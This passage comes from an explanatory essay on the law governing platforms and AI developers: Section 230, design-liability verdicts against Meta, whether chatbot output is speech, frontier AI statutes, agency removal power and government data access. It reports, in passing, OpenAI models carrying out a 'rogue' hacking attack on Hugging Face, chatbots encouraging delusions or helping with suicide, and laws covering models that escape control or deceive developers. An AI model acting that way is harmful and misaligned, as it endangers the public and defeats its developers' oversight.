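Other courts followed *Zeran* and, according to Mondaq, protected platforms that people had used to fund terrorism, spread medical misinformation or traffic human beings. Congress made an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

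Courts now disagree about whether the immunity covers recommendations. The daughter of a man murdered by a white supremacist at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, alleged that Facebook had radicalised the killer by recommending racist material. The Fourth Circuit dismissed her case and said that only Congress could narrow the immunity. The Third Circuit ruled the other way in 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, had died after copying a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok recommended to her. The judges reasoned that *Moody* treats a curated feed as the platform's own expression, so the recommendation was not information from someone else and the immunity did not cover it.

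On that view, a platform that wins the First Amendment argument can lose its Section 230 immunity as a result. The argument is appealing but not conclusive, because Congress passed Section 230 partly to protect services that make editorial choices, and a company can express itself by selecting posts that others wrote.

An AI developer has a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity, because the immunity doesn't cover anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A chatbot composes new sentences, so its developer is probably responsible at least in part. Justice Gorsuch suggested as much in 2023, during a Supreme Court oral argument in a case about YouTube. The developer would have a stronger claim if the chatbot had only quoted a web page.

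### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs found a way around Section 230 by suing over a product's design. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on photos and videos. Three young men died in a crash after their car reached 123 miles per hour while one of them was using the filter. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let their parents sue because the claim that Snap had designed a dangerous product did not depend on what anyone had posted.

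Lawyers then applied this theory to entire social networks. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies accountability* describes two such cases. In Los Angeles, a young woman called Kaley blamed features such as infinite scroll for her depression and anxiety. New Mexico alleged that Instagram's algorithms had recommended the accounts of would-be abusers to children.

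Both cases succeeded in March 2026. The Los Angeles jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70 per cent responsible (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)). A day earlier, the New Mexico jury had found, among other things, that Meta misled consumers about safety (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). The table draws on a later survey of the litigation, The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026), and on The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

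| 2026 | Case | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico against Meta, over child safety | $375 million from the jury, more than $940 million after the judge's additions | Meta plans to appeal |
| March | Kaley against Meta and Google | $4.2 million from Meta, $1.8 million from Google | Both have appealed |
| August | Nearly all states against Meta | Settlement worth up to $18 billion over ten years, with limits on how teenagers use its apps | $5 billion depends on similar deals by YouTube, TikTok and Snap |
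| October | New Mexico against Meta, over data privacy | $25 billion in penalties | Meta plans to appeal |
| October and November | Two more young plaintiffs in Los Angeles | Meta and Snap settled just before trial | None |

The $25 billion penalty concerned what Meta told consumers about their data, so it provides little evidence about the design theory. The settlements are evidence of how the companies judged their risks. The Straits Times points out that settling also spares executives from testifying, and Meta settled with the states a day after the head of Instagram testified.

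The best legal test so far came in June, when Meta and Google asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to overturn the Los Angeles verdict. Meta argued that Kaley was addicted to other people's videos and posts, which would bring the case back under Section 230 (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl refused, finding substantial evidence that design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Godoy reported for Reuters that the jury had been told repeatedly not to consider content.

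Meta has a point, since nobody would scroll for hours through boring posts. But Kuhl's reasoning is like saying that a slot machine can harm a gambler whatever pictures are on the reels. Higher courts will have to decide whether that reasoning holds. In August, Meta asked the US Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that had let a similar claim proceed (MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026)).

Design is harder to separate from content in chatbots, because the alleged harm usually comes from the chatbot's words. Some design choices still seem separable, such as the lack of an age check or a setting that makes a chatbot claim to be human.

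### Whether model output is anyone's speech

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the case. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model produces should qualify. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed product liability claims over the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

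TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation, argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) that Conway's doubt is contrary to "law and logic". One argument for protection treats the developer as the speaker. The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* emphasises the human decisions behind every answer, including the choice of training data, safety policies and standing instructions. A developer that writes principles for its model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, looks rather like the platforms in *Moody* that enforced their own standards. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* adds that courts have protected computer code, recipes and instruction manuals, so it would be odd not to protect plain sentences.

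A better argument rests on the rights of listeners and doesn't need a speaker. *The Listener’s First Amendment* relies on cases about the audience. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, and in 1976 it protected consumers' interest in learning drug prices. The article also discusses a free speech claim brought on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat. The court in that case held that a cat has no constitutional rights, but it did not decide whether a person who wanted to hear the cat might have some.

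Salib, a law professor who advises the Center for AI Safety, gives the fullest reply in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that no one with First Amendment rights communicates through a model's output. The model has no constitutional rights, and the user did not write the answer. The developer built the model to produce almost any sentence, including many that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse, so the company is no more the speaker of every output than a parent is of everything a child says. Salib would still give outputs some protection, as courts do for listening and for tools such as loudspeakers, but less than a person's own speech receives. A speaker on a panel described in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* warned that full protection would make even labelling and transparency rules much harder to defend.

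Salib's account fits well when a model gives an unexpected answer to an unusual question, but less well when the developer trained the model to take a particular approach, such as refusing racist jokes or presenting both sides of a dispute over abortion. A law that required chatbots to praise the governor would deprive their users of honest information, even if nobody is speaking. Courts will probably find a way to strike down such a law, and they could use the listeners' argument to do so without deciding whether a model's developer is the author of its output.

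Dangerous information is a harder case because a law requiring models to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon restricts content, so under TechFreedom's view it would presumably face strict scrutiny. The law might well survive, since in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training and advising terrorist groups even when the help consisted of speech. Even if model output is protected speech, developers can still face claims over defamation, incitement and true threats, as AEI acknowledges. A developer that argues in court that its model's words are its own expression also makes it easier for later plaintiffs to hold it responsible for them.

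### Early cases involving AI developers

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, made the first of these arguments against Colorado. A 2024 law there required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and claimed that the law would force it to abandon truth-seeking and promote the state's views on racial justice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side with a different argument. It said the law violated equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

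On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's law until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Companies are also protected from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after that ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked to suspend the deadlines in the case, so the order is not evidence that the speech claim is sound. The claim looks weak for a system that ranks job applicants, since employers cannot escape discrimination law by calling a rejection an opinion. It would be stronger if Colorado had tried to control what Grok tells the public about race.

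xAI has done worse in California, where a judge refused to block a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. The company appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

States have also sued developers. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general began investigating OpenAI, partly because a gunman had asked ChatGPT about busy times at Florida State University's student union on the day of a 2025 shooting there (In-House Counsel Tracker's *Law And Technology*). Florida sued in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases helped with suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific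 protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

The states avoid much of the argument about machine speech by suing over what OpenAI said about its product. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims, and Section 230 does not cover a company's own advertising. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta. The states still have to prove that the safety claims were false or misleading, which will require evidence of how often ChatGPT gave such answers and what OpenAI knew.

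### Regulating procedures in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) mostly lets platforms decide which lawful posts to allow, but regulates how they decide. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why and offer a way to appeal. The Act also gives platforms narrower immunity for users' posts than American law does. A host can be liable if it knows of illegal material and does not act quickly, which is roughly the rule that Zeran argued for unsuccessfully.

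Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create every year, including risks to children, public health and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must pay for an independent audit, give approved researchers access to data, and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These duties start four months after designation. ChatGPT's search function was designated in August, so they should apply to it from around the end of 2026.

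This approach avoids the question of whether a feed or a chatbot's answer is speech, but the company writes its own risk assessment and chooses its own auditor. Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission opened an investigation of X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million, two years later. Critics in the United States argue that a vague duty to reduce risks to public debate encourages platforms to remove lawful posts, since removing too much rarely leads to a fine.

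American courts would probably reject parts of this law. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A duty to reduce risks to public debate would also raise the problem Kagan identified in *Moody*, since a regulator would have to decide what mix of views is healthy. A duty to publish the results of tests on whether a model helps people build weapons is easier to defend, because the developer would report facts about a product without having to take a position on public affairs.

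## Regulatory agencies and the first laws for frontier AI developers

A duty to publish safety tests achieves little unless someone checks the results and acts when they are false. Legislatures usually give that job to an agency, because few legislators can judge whether a drug trial or a reactor's cooling system is sound, and they cannot pass a new statute each time an industry changes its methods. An agency can hire experts and revise detailed rules under a general law. Both advantages matter for frontier AI, where a test that is hard for the best models may become easy within months.

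American reformers of the early twentieth century also wanted to keep expert regulators away from politicians. Congress therefore gave many agencies removal protection, a rule that the president may dismiss an agency head only for cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that protection for most of those agencies. Any American AI agency will have to work within that ruling and two others about how clearly Congress must define an agency's powers.

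### The president's power to dismiss regulators

William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, joined the FTC in 1925. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal and fired him in 1933, without alleging the "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" the statute required for removal. Humphrey sued but died before the case ended. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for his estate, reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court more than that of the executive. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

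In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissals six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president. He added that voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. He considered the FTC to be using executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court.

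Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had given these agencies so much power because it expected them to be independent. She wrote that a president who can fire commissioners at will can remove everyone from the other party and use an agency to punish enemies and reward allies. Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but shared part of this worry. He pointed out that Humphrey seems to have owed his post more to party loyalty than to expertise, so the agencies had never been as neutral as the reformers hoped. But the agencies still have the power to make rules and decide cases, and the president now controls that power.

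An agency that could refuse a licence for an AI model, or fine a developer, would be using powers that Roberts called executive, so Congress almost certainly could not protect its head from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests other restraints, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority vote that needs someone from the minority party. A president could still fire the minority members and leave the commission unable to act. That would stop every release if Congress required developers to get approval first, but would stop none if they could proceed unless the commission objected.

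A body with weaker powers might keep its independence. Roberts left room for offices that only investigate and inform, so Congress could perhaps protect the head of an institute that tests models and publishes what it finds. The institute would need the developers' cooperation or another agency's help to get access to the models.

### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while she contests her dismissal. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices held that the statute entitled her to notice and a chance to respond before the president removed her, and that her removal protection was constitutional. They relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which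 had also operated largely outside presidential control.

Supporters of an independent AI regulator could reasonably argue that AI safety, like the money supply, should be managed by people who can make unpopular decisions before an election. But *Cook* depends on whether an agency has historical predecessors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far. It suggests that other agencies may need precedents from the founding era, but the First Congress created nothing like an AI regulator.

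### How clearly Congress must write

Since *Loper Bright*, which helped to defeat the net neutrality rules, an AI agency cannot expect judges to defer to its reading of an unclear statute. Suppose Congress requires a licence for every "frontier model" without defining the term, the agency applies it to a small model unusually good at designing viruses, and the developer sues. Under the old rule the agency would win if its reading was reasonable, but now the judge decides what the term means. Congress can avoid much of this risk by expressly authorising the agency to set and revise the threshold for a frontier model. A court would then ask whether the agency had stayed within that authority.

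In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have "clear" authority from Congress when it claims a very large power under an old or vague law. The FTC could not plausibly claim that its power to stop "unfair or deceptive" practices lets it set up a licensing system for AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new statute before any agency could license models. Anthropic might have used the doctrine to challenge the Commerce Department's export letter of June 2026, but the company obeyed the letter.

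Congress also has reason to be careful about delegating power, because it is hard to take back. As Gorsuch noted, a simple majority can give an agency power, but a president who wants to keep that power can veto a bill to repeal it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress can avoid this problem by putting an expiry date in the original statute.

### What the first statutes require

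The European Union, California and New York have passed laws specifically for developers of the most capable models. These laws require developers to assess severe risks, disclose information and report serious incidents, but not to obtain a licence.

All three use the amount of computing in a model's training as a sign of how capable it is. A common estimate for the main training run is:

*operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data*

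Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold for the strictest duties and below the American ones. But California also counts later training, so if the developer uses another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, the total passes California's threshold of 10^26 and the state's law applies.

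| | EU AI Act, strictest tier | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce severe risks, secure the weights | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model | Same framework and reports |
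| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
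| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) also has a lower tier for general-purpose models of ordinary ability. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models are in the strictest tier. Companies can show compliance through a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign.

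Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but the proposal did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

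In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one that later became law, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). He then commissioned an expert report, which strongly emphasised transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) follows that advice. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, how it responds to the results and how it protects its models' weights. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which outsiders would otherwise seldom learn about.

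SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Risk from lawful federal government activity does not count. The statute also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer, so a military customer can in effect use its contract to exempt a developer from parts of the law.

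The law lets employees who work on these risks report dangers to the attorney general, and it forbids the developer to punish them for doing so. This may prove the most useful part of the law, because a regulator has few other ways to learn that a developer isn't following its own safety framework.

New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's, and Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing,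 and the revenue test replaced that threshold. New York kept one important difference, its new office's power to write rules, which lets the state adjust the duties without passing another statute.

### Early enforcement in California

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged violation embarrassing because the law only requires a company to follow a safety plan of its own choosing and be honest about it.

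California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI answered that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

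CBS News lists two claims, public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both based on law much older than SB 53. SB 53's reporting duty fits the incident poorly because it mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage, or in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A claim that OpenAI had not followed its published framework might fit better. But SB 53 only penalizes a developer for breaking its framework, whereas Bonta wants a court to order secure testing and monitoring. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is just $2,500 per violation, but the court order could change OpenAI's practices more than a $1 million fine would.

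### The attempt to displace state laws

Developers and their allies complain that they may soon face fifty different sets of rules. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. The broadband programme is worth $42.5 billion in total (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

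The order did not cancel any state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks the Constitution, federal laws and treaties above state law. An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot by itself excuse a company from a California statute. An agency's regulation can displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject, and after *Loper Bright* a judge decides whether it did. The government can also ask a court to strike down a state law as unconstitutional, which the Justice Department is doing in xAI's case against Colorado. Conditions on federal money are similarly limited, because Congress sets the terms on which states receive it.

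Congress could preempt state AI laws at any time but has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt to preempt state laws, in the annual defence bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

The most detailed proposal since then is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. For three years, states could not regulate how companies develop models, but they could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors.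 Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day violation could cost $90 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. Senator Marsha Blackburn's rival draft would displace only state laws that conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither draft. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than the new Congress. Demand for regulation comes from both parties. Iowa's Republican attorney general leads a group of 15 states, including Texas and Utah, that is also seeking information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack.

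Trump's position shifted during the autumn. On September 14 he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On September 29 he hosted the heads of the largest AI companies as they signed voluntary safety commitments, including a promise of "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He seems willing to accept promises from companies but not strong binding rules, though before *Slaughter* a commissioner who disagreed with him could have pursued them anyway.

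### The lesson of the Red Flag Acts

Opponents of AI laws often cite Britain's Red Flag Acts. The Locomotives Act 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom walked sixty yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses. According to the usual account, these rules caused Britain to lose the car industry to France and Germany.

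Parliament wrote the Act when cars barely existed, with steam traction engines in mind. These could weigh ten tons or more, frightened horses and damaged the roads. Having a man walk ahead with a flag was a clumsy but not ridiculous precaution against such machines. The mistake was in the Act's definition, which covered any road locomotive that moved by a power other than an animal's. When light petrol cars arrived in the 1890s, they therefore came under rules meant for engines many times heavier. Parliament had dropped the flag from the national rules in 1878, but someone still had to walk ahead. In January 1896 a court in Kent fined Walter Arnold for driving at about eight miles an hour.

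Later that year, Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the walking escort and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour. Karl Benz had patented his car in 1886, so the old rules held back British drivers for some years, and they probably discouraged manufacturers too. It is harder to tell how much of France's early lead they explain. Parliament continued to regulate cars with the Motor Car Act 1903, which introduced number plates and driving licences while raising the speed limit to 20 miles an hour. The British industry grew under those rules.

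Critics are therefore right that a law can do damage when its authors cannot foresee what a technology will become, but the Red Flag Acts are not evidence against all early regulation. Parliament used a vehicle's source of power as a stand-in for danger because it was easy to check, and then took too long to revise that test. A computing threshold is also a stand-in for danger, but it is more likely to fail in the opposite direction, by missing a small model that better training methods have made dangerous. California's legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them.

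SB 53 also restricts developers less than the Locomotive Act of 1865 restricted road vehicles, which it held to about walking pace. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model on the day it publishes the required report. A law that required a licence for every model trained with more than a fixed number of operations, with no way to change the number, would come much closer to repeating the 1865 Act's mistake.

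### Disclosure, licensing and political leverage

One reason to start with disclosure is that regulators do not yet know enough to do more. A licensing agency has to say which tests a model must pass, and researchers still disagree about which tests predict dangerous behaviour. Published frameworks and incident reports would help settle that disagreement. California's legislature also found that voluntary reports were inconsistent, and SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable at little cost to a business with $500 million in revenue. But, as Johnston pointed out, a developer can faithfully follow a poor plan without breaking any law.

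Mark and Scher argue for licensing. They say that governments usually regulate after a disaster, as Congress did when it created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and that this may be too late for very capable AI. They want developers to show that a model is safe before they train it, publish its weights or sell access to it, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. The argument is strongest for published weights, because nobody can take them back. Mark and Scher concede that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, and an agency that took a year to approve a model would often approve one that was already obsolete.

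They take the FAA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models. *Slaughter* threatens only the nuclear commission's removal protection, because the heads of the other two never had any. Americans have still mostly trusted those two agencies to judge safety, which suggests that a licensing agency can do good work under a president's control. But frontier AI developers may have to decide whether their products can be used to watch the president's opponents, a decision that aircraft makers and drug companies seldom face.

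A frontier developer might have to make that decision, and a licence would give the government a way to influence it. Suppose a developer refuses to let a federal agency use its model for mass surveillance. A month later its application for a new model stalls, and the regulator asks for more safety tests. The regulator might be sincere, since there is nearly always a good case for more tests. The developer would need evidence from inside the government to prove that the motive was retaliation, and its competitors would be releasing models while it looked.

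In his concurrence, Gorsuch describes a broader version of this problem. A company that has displeased the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but the president can now direct several agencies at once. The FTC is already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over the dangers their products pose to consumers, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The summer's hacking incidents gave the FTC good reason to investigate, but the same officials could drop the investigation for a company that cooperated with the president on something else.

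Disclosure duties give officials some leverage, though less, because a developer that has published its report needs nobody's permission. Under the House draft, the Commerce Department would choose who may audit developers, and daily penalties would make even a minor dispute over a report expensive. Congress could limit the danger in either system by requiring published criteria, written reasons, quick access to a judge and a deadline after which an application succeeds unless the agency has found a specific risk. The deadline would sometimes let through a model that deserved more scrutiny, and Congress would have to decide whether that risk is worse than giving officials the power to delay.

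State enforcement is another safeguard, since *Slaughter* does not give the president any power over Bonta or New York's regulators. They are politicians or answer to politicians, and may have their own reasons to pursue an unpopular company. But California can sue a developer that the federal government favours, and need not act against one that is in trouble with the federal government. A federal law that completely displaced the state rules would give companies one set of duties instead of several, but it would also leave the president in control of every American agency that enforced them.

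## Government access to data that companies hold

The new AI laws let governments demand information about models, but police and intelligence agencies more often want companies' data about their customers. A phone company has records of where people carry their phones, a bank has records of what they buy, and a chatbot company may hold months of conversations about a user's health or marriage.

The main constitutional limit on such requests is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". A judge first asks whether officials carried out a search. If they did, they normally needed a warrant. A magistrate may issue one only on probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what officials may search. If they did not carry out a search, the Fourth Amendment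 required no justification, so much of the argument over new technology has been about what counts as a search.

### From wiretaps to bank records

Federal agents caught Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle, by tapping telephone lines in the basement of his office building and in the streets near his associates' homes. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) the Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was not a search, because the agents had not entered anyone's property. Justice Brandeis argued in dissent that the Fourth Amendment should protect people from unjustified government intrusion "whatever the means employed".

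The Court came round to this view in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had fixed a recorder to the outside of a phone booth where Charles Katz placed illegal bets. They never entered the booth, but the Court held that recording him was a search. Judges have since used the test in Justice Harlan's concurrence, under which officials conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society recognises as reasonable.

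The Court then decided that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in much of what they give to companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) it let investigators obtain a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank without a warrant, reasoning that he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials, which the telephone company needs to connect the call. Under this rule, called the third-party doctrine, a person loses Fourth Amendment protection for information given to a company. The rule makes sense when someone tells a secret to a friend who turns out to be an informer, but less sense for a bank's customer, who cannot use an account without showing the bank the transactions.

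### What Congress added

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968, six months after *Katz*. Police who want to listen to a suspect's calls must show a judge probable cause that the suspect is involved in one of a list of crimes. They must also show that ordinary investigative methods have failed or are unlikely to work. An order lasts at most 30 days, and officers must try not to record irrelevant conversations. These rules are stricter than those for an ordinary warrant. But the Act covered only communications that a person could hear, so it did not protect email.

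Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after a Senate investigation found that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and protesters. The act created a secret court to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government must generally show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Once foreigners began to use American email services, agencies could need an individual order to read a foreigner's messages just because an American company stored them. Congress removed that requirement in 2008 with Section 702, which lets agencies target foreigners abroad under a single yearly approval.

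The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 extended the Wiretap Act to email and set rules for stored messages and customer records. It required the government to get a warrant for messages stored for up to 180 days but not for older ones. Storage was expensive in 1986, and lawmakers assumed that anyone who left a message on a company's computer for six months had abandoned it. In 2010 the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email whatever its age. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to update the statute, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

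The 1986 Act is also hard to apply to chatbots. One of its main protections covers material that a company holds solely to store or process it for the customer. A developer that also trains its next model on users' conversations may have trouble meeting that condition.

### Seven days of location data

Under the 1986 Act, police could get many customer records with a court order that required less than probable cause. They used such orders to investigate Timothy Carpenter over a series of armed robberies. Phone companies log which of their towers a phone connects to. One company's log for Carpenter's phone covered 127 days, averaged 101 location points a day, and showed the phone near four of the robberies.

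In *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court (2018) held, five to four, that the government had conducted a search when it obtained a suspect's location records from his phone companies, and that it should have had a warrant. The majority relied partly on how much work surveillance used to take. Following one car for weeks required so many officers that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody had recorded everywhere they went. Phone location records removed that protection for everyone, including people whom the police did not suspect until later.

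The majority also refused to apply the third-party doctrine. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that people do not really choose to share them, because phones create them automatically and it is hard to live without a phone today. But the Court called its decision narrow. It set no rule for periods shorter than seven days, and Justia's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) notes that the decision did not address security cameras, other business records that might reveal location, or national security.

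### How a geofence warrant works

Police use a geofence warrant to find out from a technology company who was at a given place at a given time, whereas in *Carpenter* they already had a suspect and wanted to know where he had been. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

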